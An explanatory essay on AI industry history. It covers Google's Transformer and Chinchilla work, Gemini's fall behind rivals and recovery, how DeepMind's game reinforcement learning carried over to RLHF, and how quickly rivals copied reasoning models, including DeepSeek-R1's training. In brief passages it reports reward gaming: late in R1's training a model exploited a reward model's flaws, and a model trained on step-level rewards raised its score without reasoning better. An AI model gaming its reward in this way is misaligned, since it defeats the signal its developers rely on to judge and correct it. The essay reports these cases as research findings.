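Eight researchers working at Google published the Transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate text. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, so each step had to wait for the one before. A Transformer processes all the tokens at once. For each token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, and the better two of them match, the more of the other token's value it mixes in. If the tables Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values, the calculation is

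softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. In "The balloon hit the fence and it burst", a trained network can give "balloon" a large weight when it processes "it".

The Transformer suits chips that do many multiplications at once, and Google was already making such chips. It had used its own tensor processing units (TPUs) since 2015, at first only to run trained models for services such as search, and from 2017 also to train new ones.

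OpenAI built its first GPT model on the Transformer within a year. Google published BERT a few months later, in October 2018. GPT learns to predict the next token, while BERT learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. This training makes BERT good at interpreting sentences but poor at writing them. By the end of 2019, Google was using BERT to interpret search queries. BERT therefore improved search, which Google already dominated, while OpenAI worked on the kind of model that could become a new product.

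Google had large language models too. It demonstrated LaMDA, a chatbot with 137 billion parameters, in May 2021. By April 2022, it had at least two models better than GPT-3, counting DeepMind's Gopher and Google's own PaLM.

### The Chinchilla result

DeepMind had also discovered that AI developers, including DeepMind itself, were making models too large for the compute they used. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and analysed them in three ways.

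One method fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. The smallest models did badly because they could not learn enough, and the largest did badly because the compute ran out before they had seen much text. The best size lay in between. Another method fitted a formula to the final loss of every run:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The middle term is the extra loss from using a model that is too small, and the last term is the extra loss from training on too little text.

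Compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer who doubles the model has to halve the text. The best split is the point where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

which means that a 1% larger model would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows in proportion to C^a, where C is compute and a = β/(α + β), while the amount of text grows in proportion to C^(1−a). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5 and both should grow at the same rate. The three methods gave values for a of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had 0.73, which put most of any extra compute into the model. By DeepMind's estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger.

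The disagreement came partly from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through, when the rate was still too high. This made training on a small amount of text look less effective than it is. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

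*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, when a model of its size needed about 4 trillion. With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and expected a better result.

DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3, and beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects. It was also much cheaper to run. Hoffmann and colleagues made only this one comparison at full scale, and they also changed the optimizer and the tokenizer, so the new split between parameters and data may not explain all of the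 improvement. Developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run for millions of users.

DeepMind published these findings in March 2022, and rivals could use them immediately. Within a year, Meta had trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly the recommended ratio. Days after the Chinchilla paper, Google itself published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 tokens per parameter, an even lower ratio than GPT-3's. By DeepMind's rule, the same compute would have trained a better model with about 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens. Google started training PaLM before the paper came out, but DeepMind presumably knew the result earlier, and the two laboratories belonged to the same company.

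### Why the research did not become a product lead

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Some of the explanations people have offered for the delay fit the dates better than others.

Open publication clearly helped OpenAI, which could not have built GPT-3 as it did without the Transformer. Google obtained a US patent on the design in 2019 but has apparently never sued a rival over it. Because publication gave rivals only what Google already knew, it can explain why Google lost its head start but not why it fell behind.

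Caution better explains why Google hadn't released a chatbot. It had demonstrated LaMDA eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers from a chatbot could hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's. Two months later an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

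But Google's models were also weaker by then. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 on its capabilities index and the largest version of PaLM 2, which Google released two months after GPT-4, at 115. The PaLM 2 estimate is uncertain, with an interval of 106 to 127. Still, Google was in a hurry and is unlikely to have held back a competitive model.

Google may have held back its language models to protect search advertising, which brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue in 2022, but the evidence for this is indirect. Google was slow both to offer the public a chatbot and to sell model access to software developers, who could not use PaLM until March 2023, almost three years after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. Most of these developers weren't building search engines, so if fear for search revenue had been the main obstacle, Google should have been quicker to sell them access. General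 caution, or a lack of interest in selling models, fits this delay better.

Google also divided its effort between two laboratories. DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla, while Google Brain trained LaMDA and PaLM, and PaLM's size suggests that they didn't coordinate well. But Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM together used about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, so a merged laboratory with the same compute would still have been far behind. The more basic problem was that Google had plenty of chips but gave few of them to any one language model.

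The eight researchers who invented the Transformer left Google too late for their departures to explain why OpenAI built GPT-3 first. Two had left by the time OpenAI published GPT-3, and most of the others left in 2021. One of them, Noam Shazeer, reportedly left after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, so Google's caution seems to have caused at least his departure. Losing these researchers may well have slowed Google's response to GPT-4.

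### From Bard to Gemini 3

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. The new lab announced its first Gemini models that December. The table compares Google's models with the best rival available on the same day, using Epoch AI's scores, which are uncertain by at least a few points.

| Google model | Released | ECI | Best rival at the time |
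|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | May 2023 | 115 | GPT-4, 126 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | 117 | GPT-4, 126 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127 | GPT-4o, 129 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (update) | September 2024 | 133 | o1-mini, 137 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 145 | o1, 143 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | GPT-5 Pro, 150 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 154 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 162 |
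| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 154 | Claude Fable 5, 162 |

On these figures, which leave out the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google reached GPT-4's level in May 2024, fourteen months after that model's release. By September Google had the best model without reasoning training. It would have been the best model overall two weeks earlier, but OpenAI had since released its first reasoning models. Technological discontinuities are supposed to help followers, but this one returned OpenAI, the earlier leader, to first place.

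Google first took the top score with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, and held it from the end of March 2025 until OpenAI released o3 on April 16. Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days, from November 18 to December 11, when GPT-5.2 overtook it. The length of that lead depends on how the index combines benchmarks. In an earlier version, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 152.

How much the merger contributed to Google's recovery is unclear. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Google's management troubles, reports that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it took a year to eighteen months to turn the laboratory into the "engine room" of the whole company. That would date the change to between April and October 2024, when Gemini was catching up. But Google, alarmed by ChatGPT, had also just given language models a much higher priority, which might have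 been enough on its own. The merger was also incomplete. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that researchers stayed on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places.

### The second fall and Gemini 4

Google never released its next flagship. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised a major model for June 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*), and people expected it to be Gemini 3.5 Pro. The model missed that date and another in July. Google released smaller Flash models instead, and on Epoch AI's scores the newest of them was three points behind Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Flash models are built to be cheap, so the comparison is a little unfair, but Google's best released model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also almost three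 points behind. *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (The Business Times, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said internal tests had shown the unreleased flagship lagging in coding.

SemiAnalysis blamed this on the loss of reinforcement learning researchers and poor allocation of compute, according to *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸*, a Tencent News article by 博阳 (2026). A shortage of money cannot explain it, as Google planned to spend up to $205 billion on capital investment that year, and neither can reluctance to release chatbots. Gemini had been competing for chips with Google Cloud, which rents computing power to outside customers. The problem resembled that of 2022, except that the competing demand for chips now came from paying customers.

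On August 5 Hassabis handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, and Dean left to start a company with several senior colleagues. SemiAnalysis put Google's chance of regaining the top position at practically zero. Less than eight weeks later Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon, which by Google's account beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Bloomberg reported that some employees found the model disappointing in internal tests, which Google denied. Argon became generally available on October 13, and *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a stronger model two weeks later. The new management can't take much credit for the timing, because Fortune (2026) reported that Google had claimed to be training Gemini 4 before August.

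### Was the early research wasted?

If Google did its research to stay ahead in language models, most of that research didn't achieve that. OpenAI was using the Transformer within a year, and GPT-4 later led Epoch AI's index for about a year, longer than any model since. Google held first place twice in 2025, for less than six weeks in total. Anthropic, founded in 2021, took the top score in June 2026.

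The argument that Google's early investment helped it recover rests on its chips and people. DeepMind trained both Gopher and Chinchilla on TPUs, and Google could expand its training while relying less than its rivals on other companies' chips. Gemini's leaders included Dean, who had started the TPU project, Oriol Vinyals, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, and Shazeer, whom Google brought back in 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Without them, Google would probably have taken longer to reach first place in 2025. All three had left by August 2026, so the next few models will make it clearer how much Google's progress depended on them.

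Google's wealth is a strong competing explanation for its recovery. Meta also has a large advertising business but no comparable record of early Transformer research, and its Muse Spark 1.1 scored 154 in July 2026, the same as Google's newest model that month. Google's TPUs bring it revenue, but they also help at least one rival build more capable models, since Anthropic trains on them too. Google began building the chips with money from search, before the Transformer was invented. Its advantage in resources has twice given it time to recover, but that advantage comes more from search advertising than from being first with a language model.

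## Did early success with reinforcement learning in games carry over to language models?

DeepMind led in reinforcement learning for games from 2013 until about 2019, but it wasn't the first to build a good language model. Its methods relied on exact rewards and millions of practice games, and neither is available for text. Some of the people and algorithms carried over to language models, at OpenAI as well as at DeepMind. DeepMind's game methods became more directly useful in 2024, when it applied them to mathematics.

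### From Atari to StarCraft

In December 2013 DeepMind presented a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. Google bought the company the following month, reportedly for more than $500 million, which later gave DeepMind access to Google's chips.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had managed to write good rules of thumb for Go by hand, so AlphaGo learned from databases of human games and then from playing against itself. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and later that year AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 2019 AlphaStar reached a professional level at StarCraft II, a video game in which players cannot see most of the map.

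### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero starts with random parameters and is given only the rules of the game. For any position, its network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each training move, the program simulates 800 continuations, favoring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet explored much. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network alone.

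After the game, the software adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and π is the share of the search that went to each move. The first term trains the network to predict who will win. If it predicted 0.2 and the player then lost, the error is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second term trains the network to immediately suggest the moves that the search took 800 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better suggestions. The last term keeps the parameters small. Both players use the latest network, so the opponent is always about equally strong.

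Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 5,000 of Google's TPUs to play the games and another 64 to train the network.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time to overtake an earlier champion program | 4 hours | Under 2 hours | 8 hours |

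AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI chose Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five trained against its latest version in 80% of its games and older versions in the rest. A game lasts about 45 minutes and takes around 20,000 steps, so it is hard to tell from the final result whether any one decision was good. OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards for things like collecting resources. It also subtracted the opposing team's rewards, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

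The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2017. For each action, PPO estimates an advantage A, meaning how much better things went than expected. It then raises or lowers the action's probability by maximizing the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a successful action had a probability of 10%. PPO gains nothing by raising it above 12% until it has seen new games. This stops one lucky batch of games from ruining a good player.

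OpenAI Five used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute over ten months, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is about a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, although OpenAI Five's network had only 159 million parameters. OpenAI estimated that the system played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Both results were in a slightly simplified version of the game with 17 of the 117 characters.

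Berner and colleagues report that DeepMind's AlphaStar, trained at the same time as their own project at OpenAI, matched or slightly exceeded it in scale. OpenAI was then less than four years old, so DeepMind's lead in large-scale reinforcement learning had not lasted long.

To measure how much it had learned during the project, the Dota team trained a second agent from scratch with the final code and settings. This took only 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original compute, and the new agent won more than 98% of its games against the old one. A rival with the same code could presumably have saved most of the compute too, although some of the original compute was needed because the game itself was updated.

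### Why the methods did not work on text

A computer can play and score a complete game of Go quickly. Even if both players move at random, one of them wins, so a program can learn from its first games. An essay has no exact score, and simulating a conversation would require simulating a person. Random text also almost never earns a reward. If the correct answer is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a model that chooses tokens at random will produce it about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts.

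Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, worked on the company's Universe project, where he tried to train a program to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the work was "way too early" because a program that clicks at random gets too few rewards to learn. He also called the field's years of work on games "a misstep" and argued that developers had to build the language model first.

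Misha Laskin, a former DeepMind researcher, said in Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs* that researchers wanted general agents but kept producing superhuman players of single games. If one task takes 6 billion steps to learn, it's hard to see where the experience for thousands of tasks would come from.

Pretraining gave reinforcement learning the starting point it had lacked in language. A pretrained model already writes plausible answers, so some of its attempts are good enough to reward. DeepMind had used the same order of training in games. AlphaStar learned to imitate human play from 971,000 games before it improved through self-play, much as the first AlphaGo had done. But DeepMind lacked a comparable model of text until it finished training Gopher at the end of 2020.

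### Learning a reward from people

Developers still needed a reward for text. They got one from RLHF, which researchers had first developed for games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, was a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that showed better behavior. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these choices using

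P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the model gives to the two clips. If they are equal, the predicted chance is 50%, and if the first is higher by 1, it is 73%.

With the reward model, people had to judge less than 1% of the program's behavior. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. OpenAI began applying the method to text in 2019 and used it to improve summaries in 2020.

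In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts.
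3. The model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples.

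The small model was more helpful, but it didn't necessarily know more. RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some pretraining into the last step of training.

OpenAI's customers contributed to this success, since many of the prompts came from people trying earlier versions on its website. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN, Google's collection of public language tasks. Against the same baseline, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons and the FLAN version won 30%. The comparison favors InstructGPT because the test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers. But customers actually used the model for these tasks, and a laboratory without users would have had trouble collecting them.

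### How soon other laboratories used RLHF

DeepMind and Anthropic both published language models trained with RLHF within six weeks of the InstructGPT paper, so they must have started work before it came out. OpenAI's lead was about two and a half years if counted from its first experiments on text in 2019, but competitors had little to copy in that period because the early models weren't very useful.

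All three laboratories employed people who had helped develop the method. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote the 2017 paper. Jan Leike had worked on it at DeepMind and then moved to OpenAI, where he co-led the team behind InstructGPT. Geoffrey Irving, who took part in OpenAI's 2019 experiments, had moved to DeepMind. By September 2022 DeepMind had used RLHF to train a chatbot called Sparrow, but never released it to the public. ChatGPT came out that November. Meta took until July 2023 to release its first major chat model trained this way, Llama 2.

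### What carried over from games

The clearest link between the work on games and language models is the people who did both. Schulman worked on both PPO and InstructGPT. OpenAI says that Jakub Pachocki, who became its chief scientist in 2024, had previously led the development of OpenAI Five and GPT-4. At DeepMind, Ioannis Antonoglou worked on the Atari program, AlphaGo and AlphaZero before leading RLHF for Gemini.

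Algorithms carried over as well. OpenAI used PPO for both Dota 2 and InstructGPT, and DeepMind trained Sparrow with a method it had developed on Atari games. Neither lab could keep this advantage to itself, because both had published their algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its reasoning model R1 with a variant of PPO.

It is harder to trace whether OpenAI's infrastructure for games carried over to language models. For Dota 2, OpenAI built a system called Rapid, in which some machines played games while others updated the network. The team found that learning slowed badly if the games came from a version of the network only about eight updates old. Language model developers face the same problem when one group of chips generates answers and another trains the model on them. The Dota 2 experience probably helped OpenAI with language models, but it isn't publicly known whether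 OpenAI reused any of the code. RLHF didn't require much experience with large runs, since the largest InstructGPT model took about 60 petaflop/s-days of reinforcement learning, less than a tenth of OpenAI Five's total. That experience would have mattered more for o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024.

The Dota project may also have made OpenAI more willing to spend heavily on scale. Szymon Sidor, another member of the Dota team, told Y Combinator that scaling up existing algorithms was usually the fastest way to improve results. The project ended in 2019, shortly before OpenAI built GPT-3, so the timing fits. But the scaling laws for language models explain the decision to build GPT-3 more directly.

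These benefits were probably real but modest. DeepMind had more experience with games than anyone, but OpenAI was still first to build a model like GPT-3 and to release a popular chatbot. DeepSeek had no comparable record in games and still built a competitive reasoning model.

### AlphaProof and the return of game methods

DeepMind found a better use for AlphaZero's approach in formal mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer can check every step, so a correct proof gives as clear a reward as a win at Go. Finding enough problems to train on was difficult, so DeepMind used language models to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. This gave its AlphaProof system about 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof then learned to prove them through reinforcement learning and search.

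In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (Google DeepMind, 2024). This was the first time AI had reached silver-medal standard, though some solutions took up to three days. The AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), shares several authors, including Thomas Hubert, Julian Schrittwieser and David Silver, with the paper on the game-playing system AlphaZero.

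DeepMind's advantage lasted about a year. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, writes that Google's approach was inspired by AlphaGo and that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He doesn't say which ones, and he has an obvious interest in drawing the connection. OpenAI reached the same score without DeepMind's history in Go.

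Some researchers think reinforcement learning should play a much larger part. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) proposes replacing next-token prediction with reinforcement learning from scratch, starting on simple synthetic tasks. The Decoder reports that Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence because he thinks language models are limited by their reliance on human knowledge. By September 2026 he had recruited six co-founders (Kahn, 2026), including Wojciech Czarnecki, who had worked on AlphaStar. If Silver is right, experience with AlphaZero could become much more valuable, but some of the people who have it no longer work at DeepMind.

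## How quickly were reasoning models copied?

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. By late January 2025, about four months later, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Google had comparable models. Rivals had needed longer to catch up with GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI still had the highest-scoring model for most of the following year, because it kept releasing better models.

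### What OpenAI disclosed

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI announced o1-preview and gave scores for a stronger model, o1, which it released that December. These models write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best US high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems, o1-preview 44.6% and o1 74.4%.

OpenAI said it had taught the models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. It also published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on AIME rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute the model used for each answer.

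OpenAI didn't disclose the models' size, the training problems, the way it calculated rewards or the algorithm. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary. It wanted to leave the reasoning unaltered so that it could monitor it for signs of manipulation, but it also cited competitive advantage. Hiding the reasoning made it harder for rivals to train on it, though they did get a few samples because OpenAI published o1-preview's reasoning on several example problems.

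### The first followers

DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview about a week later. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on DeepSeek's full model, reports that QwQ solved 50.0% of the AIME problems, more than o1-preview. But QwQ got 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while o1-preview got 73.3%.

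The table lists the main models that came next. The scores are from the December 2025 version of Epoch AI's index, so some differ by a point from those in the table of Google's models.

| Model | Released | Months after o1-preview | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 0 | 135 |
| OpenAI o1 | December 5, 2024 | 2.8 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 4.3 | 139 |
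| Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | January 20, 2025 | 4.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (update) | January 21, 2025 | 4.3 | 136 |
| xAI's Grok 3 mini | February 19, 2025 | 5.2 | 141 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 5.4 | 142 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | 6.4 | 144 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 16, 2025 | 7.1 | 147 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | April 29, 2025 | 7.6 | 139 |

Google had released an earlier version of Flash Thinking in December, three months after o1-preview. The score for Grok 3 mini, the small reasoning model in the Grok 3 family, is for the version xAI offered to developers from April. Moonshot reported that Kimi k1.5 solved 77.5% of the AIME problems, slightly more than OpenAI had reported for o1.

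The full o1 was harder to match than the preview. Anthropic came within a point of it in under three months, and Google passed it in three and a half months. These dates understate OpenAI's technical lead, because OpenAI must have finished o1-preview some time before announcing it and already had o1's exam results in September.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published its method as well as R1's parameters. It built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The base model's size affected how well reinforcement learning worked. DeepSeek had first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which became repetitive as their answers got longer and hardly improved on AIME.

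At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code against tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format, but nothing judged the reasoning.

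The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used for Dota 2 and InstructGPT, normally needs a second network to predict how well an answer will turn out, and that network is usually about as large as the model. GRPO does without it by comparing the answers to the same question with each other. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

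where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are over all the answers in the group. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct answer more likely and every token in the others less likely. If three answers had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only +0.58, so the model learns most from rare successes. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

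GRPO limits the size of each update by clipping, as PPO does, and adds a small penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model. In DeepSeek's tests on a smaller model, PPO did almost as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefits were that it needed less compute and less tuning.

DeepSeek named the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words like "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had shown the model how to check its work. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was bad at following instructions. DeepSeek fixed most of these problems by starting again from V3-Base and training it in four stages.

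| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| 1. Fine-tuning on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, rewritten to be readable | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| 3. Fine-tuning V3-Base again, on 600,000 reasoning examples from stage 2 and 200,000 others | 78.1% | 78.1% |
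| 4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% |

In the last stage, a reward model scored the answers to general requests. DeepSeek used it for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer use the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model's flaws.

The finished R1 was level with o1 in competitive programming and in mathematics, where o1 scored 79.2%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1 was trained, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1 therefore matched o1 on a narrower range of tests than its best-known scores suggest.

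### Was R1 cheap?

R1 contributed to a sharp fall in technology stocks in January 2025, partly because many people thought it had cost almost nothing to train. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000. That figure assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for the 147,000 hours of chip time used to train R1-Zero and R1 and to produce the fine-tuning examples.

The $294,000 figure leaves out the cost of the base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. That implies about 2.7 million chip-hours of pretraining, which would cost $5.3 million at the same price per chip-hour, about 18 times the $294,000. Neither figure includes salaries, failed runs or experiments on smaller models.

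Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, speculatively, o1's at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute after pretraining. If so, nearly all of the tenfold difference came from pretraining, and the comparison doesn't show whether DeepSeek used less compute than OpenAI to teach its model to reason. DeepSeek could also use better methods, because V3, R1's base model, came out seven months after GPT-4o. Training R1 took little compute for a laboratory that already had a strong base model, but building that base model took a lot.

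### Discovery, imitation and o1's outputs

DeepSeek had part of the method before OpenAI announced o1, having published GRPO in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. Other researchers had been fine-tuning models on their own correct solutions since 2022. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) credits DeepSeek and Moonshot with showing "independently" that learned chains of thought improve mathematics and programming. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its competitors' independence, but either company might still not have built its model without the example of o1.

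The timing suggests that OpenAI's example mattered a lot. Many of the ingredients for reasoning models had been public for years, but six companies released one within six months of OpenAI's announcement. An Epoch AI essay compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had shown it was possible. The essay repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic already had nearly everything it needed, and most of the five months before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet went into scaling up and preparing a product.

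Better base models may also explain some of the clustering. DeepSeek's failures with small models suggest that this kind of reinforcement learning works only on a good enough base model, and several laboratories built one during 2024. A few of them might have found the method within a year on their own.

Secrecy probably slowed rivals down a little, because OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which approaches to avoid. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or to tell whether one was right, and a model trained this way learns to raise its score without reasoning better. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaZero's, but a text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and DeepSeek couldn't train a network to judge partial solutions well enough to guide the search.

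There is less evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's outputs. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say DeepSeek didn't include these answers deliberately. But V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview was released, so the answers would have come from older models.

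DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 came out. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, against 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. A model can therefore learn to reason better without seeing any of o1's text, but 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and outsiders can't inspect its training data.

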